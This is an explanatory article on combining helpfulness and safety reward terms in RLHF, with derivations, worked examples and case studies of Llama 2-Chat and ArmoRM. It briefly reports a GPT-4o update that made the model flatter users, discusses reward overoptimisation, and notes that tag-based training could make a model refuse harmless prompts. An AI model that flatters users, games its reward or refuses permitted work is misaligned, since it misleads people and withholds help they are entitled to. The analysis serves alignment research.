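# Gates, minimums and thresholds: combining reward terms non-linearly in RLHF

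## Reward models, the KL penalty and the policy that a weighted sum produces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it writes answers that the second network scores highly. Developers of chat models usually want answers that help the user and don't help anyone do serious harm, so they often score each answer several times, for instance once for helpfulness and once for safety. Each score is a *reward term*. The algorithm can only increase a single number, so developers have to choose an *aggregation rule*, a function that combines the terms into that number.

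The usual way to combine reward terms is a weighted sum. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) define their problem this way in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, where a person's preferences are a list of weights and the quantity to maximise is the weighted total. Developers have also used switches, minimums, products and thresholds. The effect of a weighted sum can be derived exactly, which makes it easier to see what those other rules change.

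### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

The pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe starts from a model that has already learned from example answers of good quality. For a prompt $x$ this model writes two answers, and a human labeller marks the better one. Most developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer $y$ a real number $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

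$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means 73%, and 2.2 means 90%. The *reward model* is a network that outputs $r(x,y)$, often a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost.

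Since only differences enter the formula, the data can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding a constant $c(x)$, called a *prompt offset*, to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, a reward model might score all answers to cooking questions five points higher than all answers to legal ones, and no comparison in the data would contradict it.

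### The penalised objective, PPO and best-of-n

A *policy* is a probability distribution over answers, and the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without moving too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

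The second term is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows when $\pi$ favours answers that the reference policy makes rare. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. With a large $\beta$ the model barely changes. With a very small one, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, explain, the model can overfit the reward and lose coherence or wander off topic. (Some papers write $\beta$ for the inverse of this number, so that a bigger value there means a weaker penalty.)

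The classic algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a batch of answers, and each answer's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. PPO then makes the answers with higher rewards than expected more likely. It also clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step.

*Best-of-n* samples $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the language model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

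Either method can optimise the reward model too far. The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against that estimate. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell, which is called *overoptimisation*. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because at any given distance from the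 reference policy the large model's score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Solving for the ideal policy

The penalised objective has a closed-form solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Fix one prompt $x$.

1. Put the penalty inside the average. The quantity to maximise becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$.
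2. Divide by $\beta$ and change the sign. Now the task is to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$.
3. Move the reward into the denominator of the logarithm as $\exp(r/\beta)$. The denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, doesn't sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its total $Z(x)$ and call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$.
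4. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, called the *tilt*, reweights each answer the reference policy could already give. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely relative to the others.

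*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that work on language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and the tilt as the evidence that updates it.

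### Adding rewards multiplies tilts

Now let the reward be a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\prod_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\, r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each reward term contributes its own factor, which does not depend on the other terms. This is the *product of tilts*, and a rule for combining rewards keeps that form only if it is equivalent to adding a separate function of each term.

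Take two answers $a$ and $b$ and compare their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)} + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta}\big(r_i(x,a) - r_i(x,b)\big).$$

The terms contribute additively to the log-odds between two answers. A safety advantage of 0.2 therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether both answers are useless or both are superb, and whether the safety scores are 0.0 and 0.2 or 0.8 and 1.0. Likewise, a gain of $w_2/w_1$ points on term 1 always offsets a loss of one point on term 2.

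The order of training doesn't matter either. Suppose we train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting policy as the reference when training for safety with the same $\beta$. If both stages reach their optimum, the final policy is the same one that joint training would have produced.

Prompt offsets also cancel. If each reward model adds its own $c_i(x)$, every answer to the prompt picks up the same extra factor, and so does $Z(x)$. A developer can therefore add the scores of two reward models whose zero points are unrelated. The scales do matter, because doubling all the scores of one model has the same effect as doubling its weight. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear transformation of a reward, by contrast, is sensitive to the unknown offset.

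The product form allows a developer to combine policies after training. Liu and colleagues show that the ideal policy for a weighted sum is a weighted geometric mixture of the reference policy and the ideal policies for the single rewards. When the weights add up to one, the reference policy drops out. Shi and colleagues turned this into a decoding method. They trained one assistant per reward, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and at each step added up the models' raw scores for the next token, using the chosen weights. With three equally weighted objectives, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than from averaging the models' parameters. On the pair harmlessness and humour, the method did worse than a model trained directly on the weighted sum. This is unsurprising because the theorem concerns whole answers and perfectly trained policies, while the method works token by token with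 imperfect ones.

### Real training stops short of the optimum

The derivation also shows that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. So one can think of training as an attempt to match $\pi^*$. One can't compute $\pi^*$ and sample from it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Researchers sometimes approximate $\pi^*$ from a large pool of answers. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference policy and reweights them by their tilts.

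*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes two ways a training run can miss $\pi^*$. The network may be unable to represent the target distribution, or gradient descent may fail to find the best policy that the network can represent. The paper illustrates the first problem with a toy model that writes strings of three tokens and earns a reward when the first and last tokens match. The model can look back only one token, so it can't enforce the match in general. The ideal policy spreads its probability over all nine valid strings, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the single string 000.

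The training algorithms also introduce a gap between $\pi^*$ and the trained policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and its relatives optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective. Some developers of reasoning models now argue for dropping the KL penalty, and the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer applies when $\beta = 0$. The product of tilts is best read as the direction in which an aggregation rule pushes a model, and its percentages are not forecasts of what a finished model will do.

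### The four-answer example

We can compare rules by arithmetic on a small invented example. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without the key. The model has four possible answers: full instructions, borderline instructions that leave out one detail, a partial answer that explains how locks work and suggests a locksmith, and a refusal. The reference policy gives each answer with probability 25%, and $\beta = 0.1$. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the rule is their plain average, so each weight is 0.5 and each tilt is $\exp(5 \times \text{score})$.

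| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Helpfulness tilt | Safety tilt | Product | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 90.0 | 1.6 | 148 | 12% |
| Borderline | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 70.1 | 2.7 | 191 | 15% |
| Partial | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 | 20.1 | 33.1 | 665 | 53% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 1.6 | 148.4 | 245 | 20% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all four. These shares depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the partial answer would get 27%, hardly more than it started with, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it would get 79%.

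The sensible answer has the highest average, but the answers in the first two rows together keep 27% of the probability, even though both score 0.20 or less on safety. The safety tilt alone would have cut their share to about 2%, and their helpfulness scores account for the rest.

Wang and colleagues identify this as the key problem with summing raw rewards and illustrate it with Bradley-Terry scores. One answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on the first quality but only 45% of the time on the second. Both answers' scores sum to about 4.4, so training doesn't favor the answer that does well on both qualities.

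Something similar may have happened in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company hasn't published the formula that combined the signals, so it's unclear whether it was a plain weighted sum.

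Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If helpfulness counts three times as much as safety, the full answer becomes the most likely, at 42%. If safety counts three times as much as helpfulness, the two unsafe answers fall below 2% combined, but the refusal gets 72%. A weighted sum rewards every gain in safety at the same rate, so a weight large enough to make the step from 0.10 to 0.70 decisive also rewards the model for going from 0.70 to 1.00 by refusing. It therefore can't enforce a minimum level of safety without also rewarding every increase above that level.

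## What changes when the rewards are not simply added

The derivation of the ideal policy never used the fact that the reward was a sum. It works for any number attached to an answer, so for any aggregation rule $f$ the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{f(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\beta}\right).$$

The combined reward still produces a single tilt, but a minimum, product or switch can keep that tilt from separating into one factor per reward term. Several conveniences of the weighted sum depend on this separation.

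### When the tilt separates

Suppose the tilt does separate, so that $\exp(f/\beta) = k(x)\prod_i g_i(r_i)$ for some positive functions $g_i$ and a constant $k(x)$ for each prompt. Take logarithms and multiply by $\beta$:

$$f(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \beta\log k(x) + \sum_i \beta\log g_i(r_i).$$

So $f$ is a sum of functions, each of a single reward term, plus an offset that depends on the prompt. The converse also holds, because the exponential of any such sum is a product, so the tilt separates exactly when $f$ has this form. The functions can be nonlinear. For example, the tilt separates when $f$ is helpfulness plus the square root of safety, or the sum of log-sigmoids that Wang and colleagues propose.

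A two-by-two test checks for this form. Pick a low and a high level for each of two terms and compute the *interaction*:

$$I = f(\text{high},\text{high}) - f(\text{high},\text{low}) - f(\text{low},\text{high}) + f(\text{low},\text{low}).$$

If the first term is helpfulness and the second is safety, $I$ is the reward that better safety adds to a helpful answer minus the reward it adds to a useless one. Dividing by $\beta$ converts it into log-odds. If $f$ is a sum of single-term functions, better safety adds the same reward in both cases, so $I = 0$ at every choice of levels. Conversely, if $I = 0$ at every choice of levels, then for any fixed levels $b_1$ and $b_2$, $f(r_1,r_2) = f(r_1,b_2) + f(b_1,r_2) - f(b_1,b_2)$, which is such a sum. With more than two terms, one runs the test on each pair while holding the others fixed.

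With scores of 0 and 1, the interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for a sum and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for a minimum. It is also 1 for a product, which equals the minimum when the scores are zeros and ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, an interaction of 1 corresponds to 10 units of log-odds, or a factor of about 22,000 in the odds.

Between 0 and 1, the minimum and the product differ. For a product, $I$ is the rise in one score times the rise in the other, which is zero only if one of the scores doesn't change. For a minimum, $I$ is the length of the overlap between the two ranges. If helpfulness goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and safety from 0.8 to 0.9, the minimum is the helpfulness score throughout. The ranges don't overlap, so $I = 0$ even though the minimum doesn't separate, and finding $I = 0$ once therefore doesn't prove that a rule separates.

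The test also has to cover score combinations that may be missing from a given set of answers. In the four-answer example, no two answers have the same helpfulness score, so some function of helpfulness alone could reproduce any policy on those four answers.

### The minimum on the four-answer example

Now score each answer to the locked-door question by the lower of its two scores, with $\beta = 0.1$ as before.

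| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Minimum | Tilt | Ideal policy, minimum | Ideal policy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 12% |
| Borderline | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 1.8% | 15% |
| Partial | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 403 | 97% | 53% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 20% |

The partial answer rises from 53% to 97%, and the two unsafe answers together fall from 27% to about 2.4%. Some of this change is due to scale. The four averages lie between 0.50 and 0.65, while the minimums range from 0.10 to 0.60, and a wider spread has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. With the plain average and $\beta = 0.025$, the partial answer would also get 97%.

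A weaker partial answer brings out the difference in shape. Suppose it scored 0.45 on both terms. To beat the refusal under a weighted sum, helpfulness would need more than 61% of the weight, and to beat the full instructions it would need less than 44%. So no weights put the partial answer first, at any $\beta$. The minimum still gives it about 88%. (A sum of the logarithms of the scores would put it first too, and that rule separates. Interaction is one way to reward balance, but not the only one.)

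The minimum gives less desirable results in the other rows. A refusal and a full set of instructions both score 0.10, and the borderline instructions are 2.7 times as likely as the refusal. The minimum treats a low helpfulness score as just as bad as an equally low safety score, so a developer who thinks harm is worse than uselessness has to make the scores reflect that before taking the minimum.

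### Prompt offsets stop cancelling

Comparing two scores with each other, or one score with a fixed threshold, only makes sense if their zero points are meaningful. The zero points of Bradley-Terry scores are arbitrary because the scores can be shifted by a different offset for each prompt. When the reward is the minimum of several scores, an offset cancels only if all the scores share it.

If either the helpfulness model or the safety model happens to score every answer to the locked-door prompt one point higher, the other model's score is always the lower one.

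| Answer | No offset | Helpfulness + 1 | Safety + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.7% | 0.01% | 60% |
| Borderline | 1.8% | 0.03% | 37% |
| Partial | 97% | 5% | 3% |
| Refusal | 0.7% | 95% | 0.02% |

The same preference data are compatible with a policy that nearly always refuses and with one that nearly always explains how to open the door. A threshold has the same weakness. If the rule counts helpfulness only when safety is at least 0.5, an offset of 0.45 lets the full instructions pass, and an offset of −0.25 blocks the partial answer.

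Products fail more gradually. With offsets $c$ and $d$, the product of helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ becomes

$$(h + c)(s + d) = hs + dh + cs + cd.$$

Adding constants to the rewards before multiplying them leaves the interaction term unchanged but adds a weighted sum of the rewards, with the arbitrary constants as weights. If the constants are large, the product behaves much like the weighted sum it was meant to replace.

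Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when they combined several reward models trained on the same preferences. They note that medians and minimums are "meaningless" if the models' scores are shifted by different constants. To fix this, they add a small penalty to reward-model training, proportional to the square of the sum of the two answers' scores in each labelled pair. The penalty pulls each pair's average score towards zero, so models trained on the same pairs have comparable zero points. Reward models that learn from labels on single answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", don't need the correction, because those labels determine the level of the scores.

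The penalty is better suited to combining several models of one quality than to setting a safety threshold, because it centres scores on the labelled answers to each prompt. If both answers were harmful, a score of zero means "about as harmful as these two". Wang and colleagues instead subtract the score of a chosen reference answer to the same prompt, such as a stock refusal for harmlessness. The offset is in both scores, so the subtraction cancels it, and zero means "as good as the reference answer".

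### Combining separately trained policies

For a weighted sum, Shi and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the single-reward policies, each raised to the power of its weight. The last two columns of the offset table illustrate this, because they are the ideal policies for safety alone and for helpfulness alone. Multiplying their square roots row by row and rescaling to 100% gives the policy for the average of the two rewards, which is 12%, 15%, 53% and 20%.

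For a minimum, multiplication is the wrong operation. Each single-term policy satisfies $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta) = Z_i(x)\,\pi_i$, and the exponential function preserves order, so

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \min_i\; Z_i(x)\,\pi_i(y|x).$$

To combine the policies with a minimum, one multiplies each policy's probability by its own normaliser $Z_i(x)$ and takes the smallest result. In the weighted product, the normalisers merge into a single constant that doesn't affect the choice between answers. With the minimum, they affect which result is smallest, and each one is a sum over every possible answer. This is the offset problem again, since a trained policy determines its reward only up to the constant $\beta\log Z_i(x)$.

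Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found a way to use the formula. They split a preference dataset into parts and trained one language model directly on the comparisons in each part, without a separate reward model. They replaced each unknown normaliser with that model's average log-probability ratio to the reference policy, measured on answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the dataset.

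To sample from the combined policy, they draw a whole answer from one of the models and keep it with a probability equal to the corrected minimum divided by that model's probability for the answer. Otherwise they draw again. The less the models agree, the more draws this takes. In the four-answer example, sampling from the helpfulness policy would keep only about one draw in 32. In a test on a Llama model, this procedure won the most comparisons against the starting model, but generation was slow. For their larger experiments, they took the minimum token by token, which is faster but only approximates the formula.

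The approximation arises because a partial answer has no score yet, only a *value* that summarises how the answer might end. With a KL penalty, the value of an opening is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, averaged over the reference policy's ways of finishing it. Suppose an opening sentence is equally likely to lead to the full instructions or to a refusal. Its value is 0.83 for helpfulness, because of the instructions, and 0.93 for safety, because of the refusal. A decoder that takes the minimum of the two values would rate this opening highly, at 0.83, even though both complete answers have a minimum of only 0.10.

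Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that when the reward is a minimum of several terms, the smallest of the single-term values is an upper bound on the true value. The largest possible gap between the two is the value function of another reinforcement-learning task, so computing it takes more training. They tested the theory on small grid mazes, not language models. In their setting, a weighted average also has only an upper bound, so decoding with a weighted sum isn't exact token by token either. The sum keeps its advantage for whole answers, where it needs no normalisers.

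Later methods for combining policies at decoding time have tended to stay close to the weighted sum. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, a 2026 paper on diffusion models, defines its target as a weighted sum of the rewards. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) maximises the worst-off objective. It takes the minimum of the objectives' expected scores over the possible next blocks of text, not of each answer's scores, so the solution at each step is again a weighted-sum tilt, with weights that the algorithm recalculates as the answer grows.

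### Jumps and kinks

Aggregation rules also differ in how they behave at their boundaries. Two nearly identical answers might both have a helpfulness score of 0.5, with safety scores of 0.499 and 0.501. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, the log-odds between them under the ideal policy are the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$.

The first example is a gate that returns the helpfulness score if safety is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise. The rewards are 0.5 and 0, the log-odds are 5, and the safer answer becomes 148 times as likely as the other. These results stay the same if the safety scores move to 0.4999 and 0.5001. The reward has a *jump* at the threshold, which shifts the log-odds by its height divided by $\beta$, however close together the safety scores are.

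The minimum has a *kink* at the same place. The two answers get rewards of 0.499 and 0.500, so the log-odds are 0.01 and the safer answer is 1% more likely. With safety scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001, the difference shrinks to 0.1%. The kink does change the effect of further training. Another 0.1 of safety adds 1 to the log-odds below a safety score of 0.5, but above 0.5 only extra helpfulness raises the reward.

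The distinction matters because reward models make errors. A minimum never changes by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, so if every score is within 0.002 of its correct value, the log-odds of two answers are off by at most 0.04 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a gate, an error of 0.002 can move a score across the threshold and shift the log-odds by 5. Adamczyk and colleagues allow for errors in the single-term values only when the combining function has a limited slope. Their theory also assumes that the function is continuous, so it does not cover a gate with a jump.

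A rule for combining rewards can have jumps without interactions, or interactions without jumps. Adding a fixed bonus to every answer that passes a safety threshold creates a jump, but the tilt still factors into a separate term for each reward. Multiplying two rewards creates no jumps or kinks, but the effect of changing one reward always depends on the value of the other.

| Rule for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ | Interaction on 0/1 scores | At the boundary | Offsets that leave the policy unchanged |
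|---|---|---|---|
| $h + s$ | 0 | No boundary | Any |
| $h$, plus 1 if $s \ge 0.5$ | 0 | Jump | Any on $h$ |
| $\min(h, s)$ | 1 | Kink | The same on both |
| $h \times s$ | 1 | No boundary | None in general |
| $h$ if $s \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 1 | Jump | None in general |

### Best-of-n depends only on the ranking

The height of a jump matters to a policy trained with PPO but not to best-of-n, which ignores the margin by which an answer wins. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the resulting distribution for the case where no two answers tie:

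$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x) = n\,Q_x\big(r(x,y)\big)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

where $Q_x(r)$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $r$. The reward enters only through that share. If a developer changes the gate to pay −100 to unsafe answers instead of zero, the log-odds between the two nearly identical answers go from 5 to 1,005. Best-of-n still returns the same answer whenever the sample contains one that passes the gate.

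A change in the ranking does affect best-of-n. In the four-answer example, the partial answer has both the highest average and the highest minimum, so both rules return it whenever it appears in the sample. With $n = 4$, that happens 68% of the time. When the partial answer is missing, the rules can return different answers, because the average ranks the refusal second and the minimum ranks the borderline instructions second. Best-of-4 therefore returns the borderline instructions 6% of the time under the average and 25% under the minimum.

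A weak KL penalty brings the ideal policy closer to this behaviour. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares ideal policies for different transformations of the same reward, each with its maximum only at the highest reward. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the KL divergence between those policies shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. The height of a jump therefore matters most when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy spread over many answers. To remove the height's influence at any $\beta$, a developer can train on each answer's rank $Q_x(r)$ instead of its reward. Gui and colleagues show that this gives the highest win rate against the reference policy at any given KL divergence, and that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of that rate.

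## Llama 2-Chat: switching to the safety reward model

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, along with Llama 2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full rule for combining the chat model's helpfulness and safety rewards. Each answer gets one score or the other, depending on a tag attached to the prompt and on whether the answer's safety score clears a threshold. These two conditions are worth considering separately because only the threshold breaks the product of tilts.

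### Why Meta trained two reward models

Detailed instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. A single reward model would have to pick the better answer and also detect whether the prompt was meant to provoke something harmful, and Meta expected it to do both badly. So the company collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, about 1.4 million in total, with separate guidelines for annotators. For safety, annotators wrote prompts they thought would elicit unsafe behaviour, chose the safer of two answers, and recorded whether each answer was safe.

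Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, including safety comparisons. The safety model's training data included 10% helpfulness data. They then tested both models on both kinds of comparison. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the annotators, where guessing would score 50%. In "clear" pairs, the annotator rated one answer significantly better.

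| Reward model | Helpfulness pairs, all | Helpfulness pairs, clear | Safety pairs, all | Safety pairs, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 94.3 |

Each reward model does better than the other on its own task. However, the safety model is a poor judge of helpfulness, while the helpfulness model judges safety nearly as well as the safety model does. These figures therefore support a specialised helpfulness model more than a specialised safety model. They also don't include a single model trained for both tasks, which is the comparison one would want.

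The safety reward model scored the safe answer higher in 94.3% of pairs where only one answer was safe, but it matched the annotator's preference in only 56.9% of pairs where both were safe.

### The rule in full

Write $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the combined score is

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

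Meta then transformed this score and subtracted the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit undoes the sigmoid that squeezed the reward model's output into the range from 0 to 1, recovering the original Bradley-Terry score. It also stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Raising a safety score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to the logit, more than the 1.39 gained by going from 0.50 to 0.80. An answer to a tagged prompt that is already very safe can therefore still gain a lot of reward by becoming slightly safer.

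Whitening usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction shifts every answer equally and has no effect on the ideal policy. The division acts like a change in $\beta$. If the standard deviation of the logits is $\sigma$, the tilt becomes

$$\left(\frac{R_c}{1-R_c}\right)^{1/(\beta\sigma)}.$$

If Meta recomputed $\sigma$ for each batch, as is common, the effective strength of the penalty drifted during training. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the penalty.

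Meta set $\beta = 0.01$ for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and $\beta = 0.005$ for those with 34 and 70 billion. These are very weak penalties. At $\beta = 0.01$, the ideal policy would give an answer $e^{100}$ times more weight than one scoring a standard deviation lower. The real models surely remained far from that ideal, since Meta trained them for only 200 to 400 PPO iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

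PPO also came late in the process. Up to the fourth of its five RLHF versions, Meta used only *rejection sampling*, which is best-of-n followed by fine-tuning. It sampled several answers to each prompt from the largest model, selected the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on the selected answers. If Meta ranked the samples with the same combined score, only the switch affected which ones it selected, because the logit and the whitening don't change the order of the answers.

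### The two gates on the four-answer example

The locked-door question shows how far apart the two branches are. The table uses raw scores and $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier examples. (The refusal's safety score of 1.00 would have an infinite logit.)

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, untagged | Ideal policy, untagged | Reward, tagged | Ideal policy, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
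| Full | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| Borderline | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 92% | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| Partial | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 8% | 0.70 | 5% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05% | 1.00 | 95% |

The model nearly always gives instructions with one detail missing when the tag is absent, and nearly always refuses when it is present. The partial answer ranks second in both cases, whereas it ranked first under the plain average, with 53%.

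The result is similar but less extreme with best-of-n sampling. With four samples on the untagged prompt, best-of-n selects the borderline instructions 68% of the time under the switching rule, compared with 6% under the average and 25% under the minimum.

### A prompt gate keeps the product form

The derivation of the ideal policy fixes one prompt and compares the answers to it. Nothing in it requires the weights to be the same for the next prompt. If $t(x)$ is 1 for a tagged prompt and 0 otherwise, and we ignore the threshold for now, the rule is

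$$r(x,y) = t(x)\,R_s(x,y) + \big(1-t(x)\big)\,R_h(x,y),$$

which is a weighted sum with weights that depend on $x$ only. The tilt still splits into one factor for safety and one for helpfulness. On any given prompt one of the two factors is always 1. On a tagged prompt, a prompt offset in the safety model also still cancels.

The drawback is that the helpfulness score does not affect the reward on tagged prompts. If one safe answer explains how locks work and another lectures the user, only the safety score determines which gets the higher reward, and when both answers are safe, that score matches annotators' preferences only 57% of the time. Two things may have reduced this problem in practice. Meta's annotation guidelines defined a good response to a risky prompt as one that addresses the danger, explains it and then offers further information if possible, so a high safety score need not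 mean a bare refusal. The helpfulness data that made up 10% of the safety model's training mix also improved its accuracy on pairs of safe answers.

The tag exists only in the training data, so a deployed model has to rely on the prompt's wording. Suppose half of all locked-door questions carry the tag and nothing in the text tells them apart. The model can then do no better than maximise the average of the two rewards. The ideal policy gives the partial answer 60% of the time, the refusal 22%, the borderline instructions 17% and the full ones 0.2%. Oddly, inconsistent tagging gives the most sensible result of the three. But the same mechanism could lead the model to refuse harmless prompts that resemble tagged ones.

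### ArmoRM learns the weights from the prompt

A tag is a crude way to vary the weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, replace it with a small neural network. Their reward model, ArmoRM, first predicts 19 separate ratings for an answer, among them helpfulness, correctness, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. A gating network then takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. The score is

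$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big).$$

Most of the ratings rise with answer length. The designers chose each constant $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

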